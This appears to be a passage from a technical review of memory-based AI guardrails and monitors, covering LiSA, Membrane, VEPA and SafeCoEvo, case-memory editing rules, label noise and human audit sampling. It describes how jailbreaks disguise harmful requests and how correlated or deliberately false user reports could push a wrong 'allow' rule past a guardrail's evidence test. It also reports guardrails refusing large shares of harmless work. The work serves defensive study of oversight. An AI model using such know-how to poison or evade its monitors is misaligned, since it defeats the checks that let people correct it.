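A model can benefit from seeing its own earlier decisions even if nobody has checked them. In *Memory Is All You Need*, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 label 600 sentences from party manifestos as nostalgic or not, and 600 tweets as civil or uncivil. In the memory condition, the prompt included the last 200 texts the model had labeled and the labels it gave them, but didn't indicate which labels were right.

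They compared this with a prompt without examples and with one containing ten correctly labeled examples. In a fourth condition, the model first worked through a fifth of the texts, learned after each one whether it had been right, and kept that whole exchange in its prompt. The scores are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalize both missed cases and false alarms:

| Task and model | No examples | Ten correct examples | Own labels, unchecked | Own labels, corrected |
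|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nostalgia, GPT-4o | 0.789 | 0.838 | 0.869 | 0.889 |
| Nostalgia, Llama 3.1 | 0.736 | 0.817 | 0.859 | 0.873 |
| Incivility, GPT-4o | 0.786 | 0.816 | 0.831 | 0.829 |
| Incivility, Llama 3.1 | 0.711 | 0.792 | 0.811 | 0.842 |

Unchecked labels worked better than ten correct examples in all four tests, and correcting the labels improved results further in three of them. The memory seems to have helped by making the models less one-sided. Llama found only 22% of the nostalgic sentences when it had no examples, 60% with ten examples and 90% when it could see its own labels. Two hundred texts may simply give a better idea of the material than ten do.

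On the incivility task, which resembles content moderation, GPT-4o scored better with its own labels in the prompt than with ten correct examples, but it missed more uncivil tweets. With the correct examples, it wrongly flagged 96 of the 300 civil tweets and missed 12 of the 300 uncivil ones. With its own labels, it wrongly flagged 70 and missed 30. A company that worries mainly about missed violations might not want that trade-off.

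The setup also avoided the conditions that make a monitor's memory risky. The prompt held the most recent texts, not the most similar ones, so the model rarely saw a wrong label while judging a near-copy of the mislabeled text. Each run ended after 600 texts, and Timoneda and Vallejo Vera do not report whether accuracy rose or fell during the run. Their result shows that storing unchecked labels does not necessarily reduce accuracy, but they did not test what happens when a search keeps returning the same few mistakes.

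### How older systems edited their case memories

Programs that classify by similarity have needed deletion rules for half a century. The simplest of them, the k-nearest-neighbor classifier, finds the k stored cases most similar to a new one and gives it the label that most of them have. Wilson proposed a way of cleaning such a memory in 1972. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) describes it in two steps:

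1. For every record, find its k nearest neighbors among the other records. If most of them have a different label, mark the record.
2. Delete all the marked records.

Tomek's 1976 version, also covered in *Study of sampling methods in sentiment analysis of imbalanced data* (2021), repeats both steps until no record disagrees with its neighbors. The idea is that a lone "block" among "allow" records is probably a mistake, and this works when mistakes are scattered. However, Cunningham and Delany warn that such rules can also delete genuine exceptions, because nothing in the memory distinguishes an exception from an error. In the contractor example, a correct "block" for a contractor without an agreement might sit among correct "allow" records for contractors who have one, and Wilson's rule would remove it.

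Other rules aim to save space by leaving out records that add nothing. Hart's condensed nearest neighbor method starts with an empty memory and adds a record only if the memory so far would have misclassified it. It has the opposite weakness of tending to keep a wrong label in a group of correct ones, because the correct records would lead the memory to predict a different label.

In 1995, Smyth and Keane made the idea of a useful record more precise by defining two sets for each stored case. The coverage set contains the cases it can be used to solve, and the reachability set contains the cases that can be used to solve it. Their method first deletes cases that others can replace and leaves the irreplaceable ones until last. Cunningham and Delany report that the best of a later family of such methods needed less than half as many cases as a leading rival and was 0.22% more accurate. In their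 own tests, Hart's method and Conservative Redundancy Removal could shrink the memory dramatically with almost no loss of accuracy on at least some datasets.

Researchers working on spam filters had a reason to combine the two aims, since spam keeps changing and a filter's memory keeps growing. In their 2004 work on a spam filter, Delany and Cunningham deleted stored emails that had caused wrong classifications, rather than those that disagreed with their neighbors. This method is close to Xiong's track-record rule, and it also needs emails with known true labels.

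### Five records, four of them copies

Suppose the monitor's memory holds five records of requests to email a customer file to a contractor without a signed agreement. The first, from Monday, is a wrong "allow" that led the monitor to wrongly allow three more requests, for a call center, a translator and an accountant. The fifth record, for a printing firm, is a correct "block."

If a memory holds four wrong "allow" records and one correct "block" record, Wilson's rule with k = 3 deletes the "block", because its three nearest neighbors are all "allow" records. Each "allow" record stays, because there is only one "block", so at least two of its three nearest neighbors are also "allow" records. The share of wrong records rises from 80% to 100%. Repeating the rule changes nothing, because the remaining four records all agree.

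Smyth and Keane's approach, by contrast, treats three of the same five records as redundant, because each of the four "allow" records can solve the others' cases, judging by their stored labels. The "block" is irreplaceable because no other record gives the printing firm's label. If the system deleted the three redundant records, it would keep one "allow" and the "block," and the share of wrong records would fall to 50%. The method can't determine which label is right, so it would also protect a lone mistake, but it doesn't count copies as support.

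A combined method can lose this advantage. Iterative Case Filtering also uses coverage and reachability, but it first runs what is effectively Tomek's repeated rule, so it would delete the "block" before comparing any coverage sets.

### Why a consistency gate made memories worse

Chen and colleagues tried the same majority test as an admission rule. Their consistency gate, mentioned earlier, stores an answer only if it agrees with most of the retrieved records. The gate helped or made no difference with all five models when the memory started out mostly correct, but did harm with all five when it started out mostly wrong. In a further test with three models on new topics, the average share of wrong records was 73%, 75% and 93% without the gate, and ended above 99% for all three with it.

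The monitor in the worked example from the section on drift shows how the same gate can help or harm. The table gives the share of wrong labels among the new records it stores:

| Wrong records in the memory | Wrong new records, no gate | Wrong new records, with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.8% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 18.7% | 9.6% |
| 40% | 38.8% | 34.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 60% | 61.2% | 65.4% |
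| 80% | 81.3% | 90.4% |
| 90% | 89.2% | 97.5% |

With the gate, this memory drifts toward 0% or 100% wrong instead of settling near 13% or 87%. The gate would work very well in a test on a clean memory. But a new kind of case has no majority yet, so the gate must let the first verdict in unchecked, and later verdicts then have to agree with it.

Chen's group limits its conclusion to this simple gate. Some systems weigh agreement against other signs, such as how recent or novel a fact is, but nobody has run those systems in the same loop.

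### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between records is weak evidence when their labels were copied from one another. Even when the labels were decided independently, agreement supports a label only if each record is more likely to be right than wrong on this kind of case. If three independent records are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, because the policy is easy to misread on this point, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

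Asking the same model again hardly helps with either problem. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) presents a rule for deciding which facts enter an assistant's memory. The model rates five times, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source text supports a new fact, and the system stores the fact if the average is at least 0.7. Using ten ratings instead of one reduced the share of wrong stored facts by at most one or two percentage points.

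This gate was useful because of what it compared facts with. Despite the similar name, it doesn't check whether a fact fits what the model wrote earlier. Zhang and Li gave it equal numbers of right and wrong facts. With short, clear source texts, only 1.2% of the facts it stored were wrong. In two tests with real conversations, it compared each fact with a memory to which they had already added the correct version, and 34.1% and 36.7% of the stored facts were wrong. Rejecting facts at random left the share near 50%.

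The gate rejected a larger share of correct facts when people stated them less plainly. It rejected 7% in one set of conversations and 42% in the other, where people had often only implied the facts.

A monitor could check the facts in its records against a source before storing them. In the contractor example, it could store "the recipient has a signed agreement" only if the company's register supports it. But Monday's reason, that the designer is a contractor working for the company, was true. The monitor misapplied the policy, so checking the facts alone would not have kept the record out of memory.

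Whether counting copies only once improves a majority rule depends on how the system recognizes a copy. Chen and colleagues tried a similarity search that returned only one record for each distinct answer. In memories that started with nine right records and one wrong, this raised the share of runs ending in capture from 3% to 90%. The search reduced the nine right records to one vote, the same as the wrong record had. Unrelated records also filled most of the remaining places in the prompt, which may have contributed. A system should therefore merge records only when their provenance shows that one influenced another.

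### Filtering by confidence, another model, outcome or age

Filters that don't rely on agreement within the memory have other blind spots:

| Filter | Mistakes it removes | Mistakes it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Those the monitor was unsure about | Those it was sure about |
| A different model | Those that only the monitor makes | Those that both models make |
| Later outcome | Those that lead to a complaint or visible harm | Those that nobody notices |
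| Expiry after disuse | Those on cases that no longer come up | Those on common cases |

Confidence is the easiest criterion to use, since the monitor can report it with every verdict. In self-training, though, confidence thresholds kept the mistakes that the model was surest of, and a memory can also raise the monitor's confidence in copied mistakes. Monday's "allow" might have failed a threshold, because the monitor had no close precedent and could have been unsure. Thursday's request came with a nearly identical approved case, which would probably have made the monitor more confident, so the copied mistake would have been more likely to pass. Measuring confidence without precedents in the prompt would avoid this.

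A milder option is to store every verdict but mark where it came from. Chen and colleagues expected such marks to protect memories that were mostly wrong, but the marks lowered the rate of capture in only two of five models. The rate of wrong answers fell from 80% to 22% in one model and rose from 31% to 58% in another. As noted earlier, a record's origin doesn't show whether its label is right.

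A different model helps less the more often it shares the monitor's mistakes. Suppose a monitor and a second judge each err on 10% of cases, and only the verdicts on which they agree are stored. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 1.2% of the stored verdicts are wrong. This rises to 5.6% if the judge also errs on half of the cases that the monitor gets wrong, and to 10% if they always err on the same cases. AgentTrust uses a second judge in this way. The judge should see neither the monitor's verdict nor the retrieved records, so that its mistakes stay separate from the monitor's.

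Expiry requires no judgment, and it kept Xiong's memories small with little loss in performance. It also helps when conditions change. When the group rearranged the health-records tasks so that their type changed twice during the run, deleting records by both disuse and track record worked better than deleting by track record alone. Expiry could also help a monitor when the company changes its policy, but removing every record made under the old rule at once would be safer.

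However, disuse is a poor sign that a record is wrong. Wrong records about a common type of request are retrieved every day, so they never expire, while a correct "block" for a rare attack may go unused for months. The detector kept a record only if it was retrieved at least twice in 300 cases. If only one case in 1,000 is similar enough to retrieve that "block," it has about a 4% chance of surviving each 300-case period. A monitor that uses expiry should exempt records of confirmed violations.

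Of these filters, only outcomes can reveal a mistake that the monitor and every other model would make. Filtering by outcome worked best in Xiong's experiments, but the researchers knew the right answer to every task, which a company rarely does. A company could keep new verdicts out of retrieval until someone has confirmed them. LiSA similarly requires a minimum of evidence before it relies on a stored rule. Most verdicts would never enter the memory without someone's confirmation, so people would have to check at least a sample of them.

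## Guardrails that learn from corrected mistakes

LiSA and Membrane, two guardrails introduced at the start, update their memories only after something outside the guardrail has judged its verdicts. LiSA relies on user reports, and Membrane in live use relies on a second model. Both improved during simulated use, which suggests that memory can improve a guardrail when it receives corrections, and that the improvement depends heavily on them.

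### From user reports to rules

Kim and colleagues, working at Google, designed LiSA for a guardrail whose model never changes. The system works in a daily cycle:

1. During the day, the guardrail allows or refuses each action, and users report wrong verdicts along with the right label.
2. At the end of the day, a stronger model reads the new reports and writes up to three broad rules, each with a recommended verdict.
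3. Ordinary code merges rules with similar wording and adds up the evidence for them.
4. The code also looks for groups of similar reported cases with conflicting labels, and writes narrow local rules for both sides of the conflict.
5. The next day, the system searches the rules for each new action. It shows the guardrail at most two broad rules, two local rules and five similar past cases.

If the search finds no usable rule, the guardrail decides as it would without a memory.

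In the contractor example, someone might report that a customer file went to the freelance designer. LiSA could then write the broad rule "Do not send customer files to outside contractors." That rule is too strict, so the guardrail would soon refuse a contractor with a valid agreement, and another user would report the refusal. Because the two reports concern similar cases but have opposite labels, LiSA would then write two local rules, one for allowing such requests and one for refusing them.

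The code builds a local rule's text from details that differ between the two sides. If the reports left out whether the contractor had signed an agreement, the rule would have to use some other difference. One pair of rules printed in the paper covers telling others that a friend attended a lecture. It correctly separates public lectures from meetings of fringe groups. But Emily "expressed concern" while Sarah "shared her growing fears," and the pair also lists this as a decisive difference, though it has no obvious bearing on privacy.

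Even so, the local rules accounted for most of LiSA's gain over a memory of broad rules alone. With correct reports, LiSA reached a final F1 score of 0.962, averaged over three benchmarks, compared with 0.931 without local rules.

### How much evidence a broad rule needs

A rule that one report supports and none contradicts has been right every time, but this is weak evidence. LiSA therefore calculates how low the rule's true accuracy could plausibly be. Let s be the number of confirmations and c the number of contradictions. If every accuracy between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, the evidence turns this into the probability distribution

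Beta(1 + s, 1 + c)

LiSA takes the 5% quantile of this distribution, a value that the true accuracy exceeds with 95% probability. It shows the rule to the guardrail only if that value is at least 0.55. With no contradictions, the quantile is simply 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), which gives 0.22 for one confirmation. Some other values are:

| Confirmations | Contradictions | 5% quantile | Does the guardrail see the rule? |
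|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.22 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0.549 | No |
| 5 | 0 | 0.61 | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 0.53 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 0.57 | Yes |
| 20 | 0 | 0.87 | Yes |

Local rules are exempt from this test because they exist to warn the guardrail about conflicts, and most conflicts involve only a few cases. One wrong report next to one correct report is therefore enough to create a pair of local rules. The guardrail does receive the number of cases supporting each side, along with instructions to check whether each rule fits the new action.

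### What wrong reports do to different memories

Kim's group used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, as the guardrail. They simulated 10 days of 50 cases each on two privacy benchmarks, and five days of 60 cases each on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents. They then repeated the test with a share of the reported labels flipped at random.

Kim's group compared LiSA with three other memory systems. Synapse stores each corrected case and retrieves similar ones. ReasoningBank turns failures into written lessons. AGrail, described earlier, maintains a checklist. The group had to adapt Synapse and ReasoningBank, which came from research on agents with longer tasks. The original ReasoningBank also learns from successes, which this test did not supply, so its scores here are for a reduced version.

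| Memory | F1, all reports correct | F1, 10% flipped | F1, 20% flipped | Gain over no memory that remains at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 | – |
| AGrail | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 | 36% |
| Synapse | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 | 62% |
| ReasoningBank | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 | 33% |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 | 69% |

ReasoningBank had the steepest fall because its lessons, like other general rules, can spread the error in one wrong report to many later cases, and it applies them without waiting for more evidence. Synapse's stored cases affect only similar new ones, so correct reports helped it less and wrong ones hurt it less. Synapse overtook ReasoningBank when 20% of the labels were flipped.

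LiSA lost more points than Synapse, 0.045 against 0.028, but stayed well ahead because it started much higher. Most of its resistance came from the evidence test. With 20% of labels flipped, LiSA scored 0.854 when it showed the guardrail every broad rule it retrieved, 0.883 when it filtered rules by their plain accuracy, s / (s + c), and 0.917 when it used the Beta quantile instead. With correct reports, removing the test barely changed the average, so a company could leave it out, see no harm in a clean trial and discover its value only when users begin to disagree.

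If a monitor has only two possible answers, flipping a corrected label restores the guardrail's original wrong verdict, since every report concerns a mistake. At the 20% level, about a fifth of the guardrail's mistakes entered the memory as if they had been right. A monitor that stored all its own verdicts would store every mistake this way. It would also store its correct verdicts, which LiSA never receives, so the test does not predict how such a monitor would perform.

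LiSA also gets outside help from the stronger model that writes its rules. When Flash-Lite wrote the rules itself, again with correct reports, the final score fell from 0.962 to 0.915, so about a third of LiSA's improvement depended on the stronger model.

Some of the same researchers later replaced the written rules with executable ones in *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026). VEPA first converts each action into fixed fields, such as the type of data, the recipient and the authorization. A language model then proposes rules over those fields. Ordinary code rejects any set in which two rules could give opposite verdicts on the same action, and counts how many previously correct verdicts a change would reverse. As in LiSA, a new rule needs supporting evidence before it takes effect, and it can stop applying when later feedback contradicts it. VEPA outperformed LiSA and AGrail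 on actions that its active rules covered, including when some feedback was wrong.

Executable rules make contradictions easy to find, but a set of rules can be consistent and still wrong. A language model also fills in some of the fields. If the model marked the designer's authorization as "signed" when it should be "unknown," the rule would correctly process a false description.

### Pairing each block with something to allow

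Membrane addresses a different problem. A guardrail whose memory contains only attacks can refuse anything that looks like one, so Choi and colleagues give every record both a blocking and a permitting side. For example, a record about weapons questions presented as fiction or research might block requests for working instructions but permit brainstorming about safety protocols.

The group tested Membrane against six kinds of jailbreak, a prompt that disguises a harmful request to get it past a model's safeguards. Membrane classifies its records by the disguise and not the subject. A request for places to sell ivory and a request for a hateful email, for instance, both count as "persuasion." To write a record, the system goes through five steps:

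1. The guardrail judges a harmful request and a harmless counterpart.
2. The system notes whether the guardrail missed the attack, refused the harmless request or judged correctly.
3. A planning model looks at the records retrieved for this pair. It creates a new record, updates an old one, deletes one that misled the guardrail, or changes nothing.
4. A writing model fills in both sides of the record, taking the permitted side from the harmless request.
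5. Ordinary code rejects malformed records and near-duplicates, and keeps the memory to at most 200 records.

In step 3, the planner's decision depends mainly on whether the memory already covers the pattern, so a missed attack does not automatically produce another record. This keeps the memory from filling up with copies of one lesson.

To see what each part contributes, Choi's group built the system up in stages and froze each memory before testing it. HarmBench contains harmful requests to a chat model, and AgentHarm contains tasks for agents. The figures are averages over the six jailbreaks and the undisguised requests:

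| Memory | HarmBench attacks missed | HarmBench harmless requests refused | AgentHarm attacks missed | AgentHarm harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.8% | 4.3% | 36.2% | 14.3% |
| Plain past requests with a verdict | 42.4% | 1.9% | 30.3% | 12.7% |
| Records with a blocking side only | 15.5% | 13.7% | 18.7% | 27.3% |
| Two-sided records, written without harmless counterparts | 13.7% | 12.2% | 20.8% | 29.3% |
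| Two-sided records, written from pairs | 13.2% | 3.7% | 22.3% | 13.2% |
| The same, plus a check that each record is relevant | 11.2% | 3.9% | 21.7% | 14.0% |

With one-sided records, the guardrail caught many more attacks, but it refused three times as many harmless requests on HarmBench and nearly twice as many on AgentHarm. Adding an empty space for exceptions hardly helped. False refusals fell back to about their original level only when the writing model had a real harmless request to work from.

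The second row is the most relevant to a monitor that stores its own decisions. The memory tested there held past requests, each paired with what the paper calls "the guard's verdict," and it reduced both kinds of error. But elsewhere the paper uses "verdict" for the judgment of whether the guardrail was right, so it is unclear whether these labels had been checked. The memory was also frozen, so the guardrail could not copy a wrong label and store it again.

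Choi's group synthesized the harmless requests for HarmBench, and human raters found that few in a sample looked suspicious, so the low refusal rates there describe fairly ordinary traffic. But Membrane also helped on two collections of harmless prompts that look harmful, both built by other researchers. Adding the memory to the same guardrail cut wrong refusals from 16.0% to 9.1% on the first collection and from 56.9% to 33.5% on the second. With the memory, the guardrail still blocked about 90% of the plainly harmful prompts in the first collection.

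Two earlier guardrails with one-sided memories refused far more harmless tasks on AgentHarm. Averaged over the six jailbreaks, the results were:

| Guardrail | Attacks missed | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| GuardAgent | 22% | 53% |
| AGrail | 42% | 31% |
| Membrane | 30% | 10% |

Membrane did better than AGrail on both measures. GuardAgent let through fewer attacks, but it stopped half of all legitimate work, which would make it of little use to most companies. GuardAgent's memory may not be the cause of these refusals, because ShieldAgent refused about as many harmless tasks and had no such memory in this comparison. The staged test above is better evidence that one-sided records cause false refusals, because it changed the memory and kept the same guardrail.

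### Learning during live use

In another experiment, Choi's group let the memory keep changing. They prepared it on five of the six jailbreaks, then sent a stream of requests that used the sixth. The guardrail judged each request before it could learn from that request, and no request was repeated. The reviewer model from another family, described earlier, judged each outcome. There were 12 streams, one for each jailbreak on each of two benchmarks.

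By the end, a score that combines caught attacks and permitted harmless requests had clearly improved on 11 of the 12 streams, compared with the same memory frozen at the start. On the remaining stream it barely changed. False refusals also rose on 11 of the 12. These are the averages over the six streams on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Attacks missed, frozen memory | Attacks missed, after learning | Harmless refused, frozen memory | Harmless refused, after learning |
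|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 23% | 13% | 3% | 5% |
| AgentHarm | 44% | 20% | 6% | 14% |

The largest change came with an attack that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. On AgentHarm, learning lowered Membrane's miss rate on these attacks from 73.9% to 34.5%, while the share of harmless tasks it refused rose from 5.1% to 17.0%.

Half of the requests in each stream were attacks, which makes the trade-off look better than it would in most companies. If only 100 of 10,000 tasks were attacks and the AgentHarm averages applied, learning would stop about 24 more attacks and refuse about 740 more harmless tasks, or roughly 31 for each extra attack stopped. Ordinary work would probably cause fewer false refusals than the benchmark's harmless tasks, which closely resemble the harmful ones. Even so, a company should measure false refusals on its own traffic before letting such a memory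 update itself.

The reviewer seems to have made few damaging mistakes. Replacing its labels with the true ones changed the final HarmBench score by at most 1.6 points for any attack. The group reports no such comparison for AgentHarm. HarmBench is also a favorable case for a second model, because its requests are harmful by general standards that any capable model has learned. A reviewer would have much more trouble judging a file sent to the freelance designer, because nothing in the request shows whether an agreement exists.

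The benchmark also helped Membrane in a way that real traffic would not, by pairing every attack in the stream with a matching harmless request. The staged test showed how much the records depend on these requests. In live use, the system would have to generate them itself. Choi's group did this with a language model when preparing the HarmBench data, but has not tested it during a stream.

### Treating the guardrail's decisions as open to revision

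*SafeCoEvo* (September 2026) deals more explicitly with the guardrail's own verdicts. After each task, a separate model reads what the agent did, what the guardrail decided and how the benchmark's evaluator judged the outcome. It can then revise the written guidance the agent receives on later tasks, which includes stored lessons, procedures, limits on what the agent may do, and advice on interpreting the guardrail.

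The guardrail's verdict governs the current task, but the instructions for writing lessons state that such decisions "are not immutable statements of task safety for future learning." The lesson writer has to look at the original request, the agent's authorization and the result. It must not assume that a block was right because the guardrail intervened, or excessive because the task failed. If a block was wrong, the lesson should describe the conditions that make the action acceptable. The lesson must never teach the agent to reach the same result through another tool.

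This approach could prevent Monday's verdict from becoming a precedent. The monitor would keep its "allow" as a record, and only the evaluator's finding could turn it into guidance. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked an agent to fix power outages in the northern part of a city. The agent noticed that it could not tell which grid the user meant, but sent a repair crew to one anyway. The resulting lesson was that agents should not take consequential action after noticing an ambiguity they haven't resolved. A similar lesson would have applied to the contractor's missing agreement.

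The test used a stream of 1,024 tasks, some with attacks hidden in the agent's tools. With fixed guidance, 28.4% of tasks ended unsafely and 43.8% succeeded. Revising the guidance lowered unsafe outcomes to 18.0% and raised successes to 75.2%. The full system also retrained the guardrail halfway through, which lowered unsafe outcomes further, to 14.0%.

On 200 new tasks with attacks, the revised guidance cut unsafe outcomes from 20% to zero, but on 100 new tasks without attacks, it raised them from 17% to 23%. Retraining the guardrail on experience from the whole stream brought the figure back to 17%. A difference of six tasks could be chance, but it illustrates why accurate feedback is not enough, since a lesson that is right about the case it came from can mislead in a new setting.

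### Where the corrections came from

The tests of LiSA, Membrane and SafeCoEvo show that a guardrail can use a memory of outside corrections to make better decisions on new cases, even when some of the corrections are wrong. They don't measure what happens when a guardrail has only its own verdicts to learn from. LiSA received reports on every mistake it made, Membrane had its reviewer and matched pairs, and SafeCoEvo had the evaluator's judgment of each task.

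AGrail's original tests come closer to testing a guardrail that learns from itself, because AGrail's own model writes and edits the stored checks. Luo and colleagues found that AGrail performed best when it kept updating its memory during the test, and that a frozen memory was still better than none. These results are encouraging, but a guardrail can score well overall and still repeat the same errors on some kinds of cases.

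These streams were all simulated from benchmarks. Evidence from real traffic comes from a system that retrains its model instead of using a memory. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that the security company Sangfor has updated this way since April 2026. The system looks for unfamiliar clusters of conversations, but a security team has to confirm each new threat before the guardrail learns from it. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people having to take over the update.

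Ming's group also noticed that the guardrail's mistakes on an unfamiliar threat mostly went in one direction, either blocking nearly everything or missing nearly everything. User reports from such a period would mostly have the same label, unlike the randomly flipped labels in LiSA's noise test.

### When reports are correlated, strategic or missing

LiSA's evidence test treats every confirmation as separate evidence. If 20% of labels are wrong at random, the chance that five reports on one subject are all wrong is about 0.03%. But suppose five people on the marketing team mistakenly believe that contractors don't need an agreement, and all report the guardrail's refusals as errors. Five confirmations give a quantile of 0.61, which is high enough for the wrong rule to take effect. If the five reports express one shared opinion, they should count as one confirmation, which gives a quantile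 of 0.22.

The way LiSA counts makes this easier. A new rule starts with one confirmation for every report in that day's batch that has the same label as the rule, and one contradiction for every report with the opposite label, whatever the reports are about. Five unrelated complaints about false alarms could therefore give a new "allow" rule enough support on its first day. When LiSA merges similar rules, it adds their counts, so merging two rules from the same batch can count the same reports twice. One rule printed in the paper had 170 confirmations. No stream had more than 500 cases, and the guardrail got most of them right, so some reports were probably counted more than once.

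Uneven reporting creates a bias even when every report is true. In the earlier example with 1,000 actions, the monitor missed 20 violations and wrongly blocked 30 harmless actions. Suppose users appeal all 30 blocks, but the company hears about only five of the missed violations. If all 35 reports arrive in one batch, a new "allow" rule starts with 30 confirmations and five contradictions, which gives it a quantile of 0.73. A new "refuse" rule starts with five confirmations and 30 contradictions, which gives it a quantile below 0.1. The guardrail would not receive the "refuse" rule, even if the rule correctly prohibited sending customer files without an agreement. A local rule could still include the warning, but only if a similar case had been reported with the opposite label. Counting only reports on the same subject would remove much of this bias.

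An employee or attacker could exploit the same weakness by filing false reports. In the poisoning tests, Membrane held up fairly well when an attacker influenced its feedback, but nobody has tested LiSA against deliberately false reports. *Persona Guardrail* describes some useful precautions. It limits how many examples can come from one source, and it keeps variants of the same attack in one group when it divides examples between developing a change and testing it. Reports can start an investigation, but they never change the active policy automatically. A version of LiSA could similarly count only one confirmation per incident or team and require a person to approve any rule that permits more than before.

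LiSA adds nothing to its memory when no reports arrive, and SafeCoEvo's instructions call for no change without verified evidence. The guardrail keeps making the mistakes that nobody reports, but it does not turn them into new precedents.

A wrong rule that already has influence keeps it when nobody reports its mistakes, because only a report can contradict the rule. An "allow" rule with ten confirmations falls below LiSA's threshold at the third contradiction. If people notice and report one in four missed violations, the rule would cause about 12 of them on average before it fell below the threshold. The rule with 170 confirmations would need more than 100 contradictions. If the company's policy changed, deleting that rule by hand would be much faster than waiting for enough reports.

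## How human audits can keep the memory accurate

If no user reports a mistake, it stays in the memory until someone looks for it. In an audit, a person judges a sample of the monitor's verdicts, and the system corrects the records that turn out to be wrong. Xiong's simulated reviewer, which checked every new record, improved accuracy more than the model filters did, but most companies can afford to check only a small share. How much those checks help depends on when people make them, which records they choose and what they do after finding a mistake.

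### Why early checks are worth more

In their experiment with invented facts, Chen and colleagues tested the timing of checks, starting from memories in which nine of the ten records were wrong. They added the correct answer to the memory in 15 of the 150 rounds, either the first 15, the last 15 or 15 spaced evenly throughout.

A short calculation predicts which schedule should work best. Adding a correct record to a memory of n records leaves the number of wrong records unchanged, so

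new wrong share = old wrong share × n / (n + 1)

If all 15 correct records come first, most of the terms cancel:

10/11 × 11/12 × … × 24/25 = 10/25 = 0.40

If they come last, the memory has already grown to about 145 records, and the same 15 additions multiply the wrong share by only 145/160, or 0.91. Taking the logarithm of each factor and dropping the minus sign turns the product into a sum, the total dilution. For n₀ starting records, T rounds and R checked records, it is:

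- **All first:** ln((n₀ + R) / n₀) = ln(25/10) ≈ 0.92
- **Spread evenly:** about (R/T) × ln((n₀ + T) / n₀) = 0.1 × ln(16) ≈ 0.28
- **All last:** ln((n₀ + T) / (n₀ + T − R)) = ln(160/145) ≈ 0.10

| When the 15 correct records arrive | Dilution | Wrong share multiplied by | Runs ending in capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92 | 0.40 | 20% |
| Evenly | 0.28 | 0.76 | 33% |
| Last | 0.10 | 0.91 | 40% |
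| Never | 0 | 1 | 47% |

The measured order matches the prediction, although the differences are less extreme than predicted. The percentages are rough because each comes from only 15 runs. Without any checks, 47% of these runs ended in capture, compared with 79% in the larger set of 220 runs described earlier. The order is more reliable, since it held for all five models and again in a later test with 220 runs per schedule and larger numbers of checked records.

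The timing of correct records mattered more than their number. Five at the start worked as well as 15, with 20% of runs captured in each case, while 45 at the end worked no better than none.

For a monitor, "early" means when a group of similar cases still has few records. Adding a correct record to a group of two cuts the share of wrong records by a third, but adding one to a group of 100 cuts it by only about 1%. A company could therefore have a person check the first few verdicts on any case that has no close match in the memory. In the contractor example, a person would have checked the verdict on Monday's request before Thursday's request arrived.

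Checking a random old record, and correcting it if it is wrong, reduces the share of wrong records about as much as adding a correct record. If a share f of n records is wrong, the check finds a wrong record with probability f, and correcting it lowers the wrong share by 1/n. The average reduction is f/n, compared with f/(n + 1) for adding a correct record. Checking records that are more likely to be wrong can remove more error. If 0.5% of all records are wrong, but 5% of those selected for checking are, each check removes ten times as much error on average as a random check.

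### Why audits have to continue

The formula assumes the cases stay the same. But new kinds of case keep arriving, each with its own early period, and a change in the policy or the facts can make a correct record wrong. Suppose the monitor rightly blocks a file for a printing firm that has no agreement. If the firm signs one a month later, the old "block" becomes a misleading precedent.

*Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) measured how outdated records affect assistants that remember personal facts. The assistants passed 75.8% of test questions when all the retrieved facts were current, but only 6.0% when some were outdated. Some of that gap may be because the questions that attract outdated facts are harder. The researchers also prove that a search using only similarity and age can't always distinguish a current record from an outdated one.

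Their system labels each fact with its subject and attribute, so that a newer value can replace an older one. A monitor's record could similarly list the facts its verdict depended on, such as "printing firm: no agreement." When the company's register changes, the system could set aside every record that relied on the old entry and send the most frequently used ones to a person.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at a planned time, so it doesn't suit continuous auditing. A manager who checks the results every week and stops as soon as they look good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes intervals that stay valid however often someone looks. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, at 5.4 percentage points instead of 3.4 in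 the paper's simulation of 10,000 items, where people labeled about a fifth of them.

### What 300 random checks find

Suppose a memory holds 10,000 records, of which 9,800 are marked "allow," and 0.5% of those, or 49, are missed violations. A random audit of 300 records finds between one and two of them on average, and about 22% of such audits find none. A company whose audit found none could conclude only that missed violations probably make up less than 1% of the memory, which could still mean almost 100 of them.

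The same audit would include only six of the 200 "block" records, too few to say much about false alarms. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the records into groups, drawing a random sample from each and weighting each result by the size of its group:

overall error rate = sum over groups of (group's share of all records) × (error rate in its sample)

Good groups separate risky records from safe ones. Suppose 800 of the "allow" records involve sending data outside the company, and these include 40 of the 49 missed violations. Checking 200 of these 800 records would uncover about ten violations. The other 100 checks could go to the remaining records, so the company still has some evidence about every group.

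Auditors can also group decisions by the monitor's confidence, even if it is unreliable as a probability. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026; a different Choi from the one behind Membrane) simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions, grouped by the confidence it reported. With 200 human labels divided in proportion to group size, the typical error in the accuracy estimate was 2.46 percentage points. Dividing them equally between the groups raised the error to 4.56 points, because most of the answers were in a few large groups. Equal division was therefore worse than random sampling without groups, which would have given an error of about 2.8 points.

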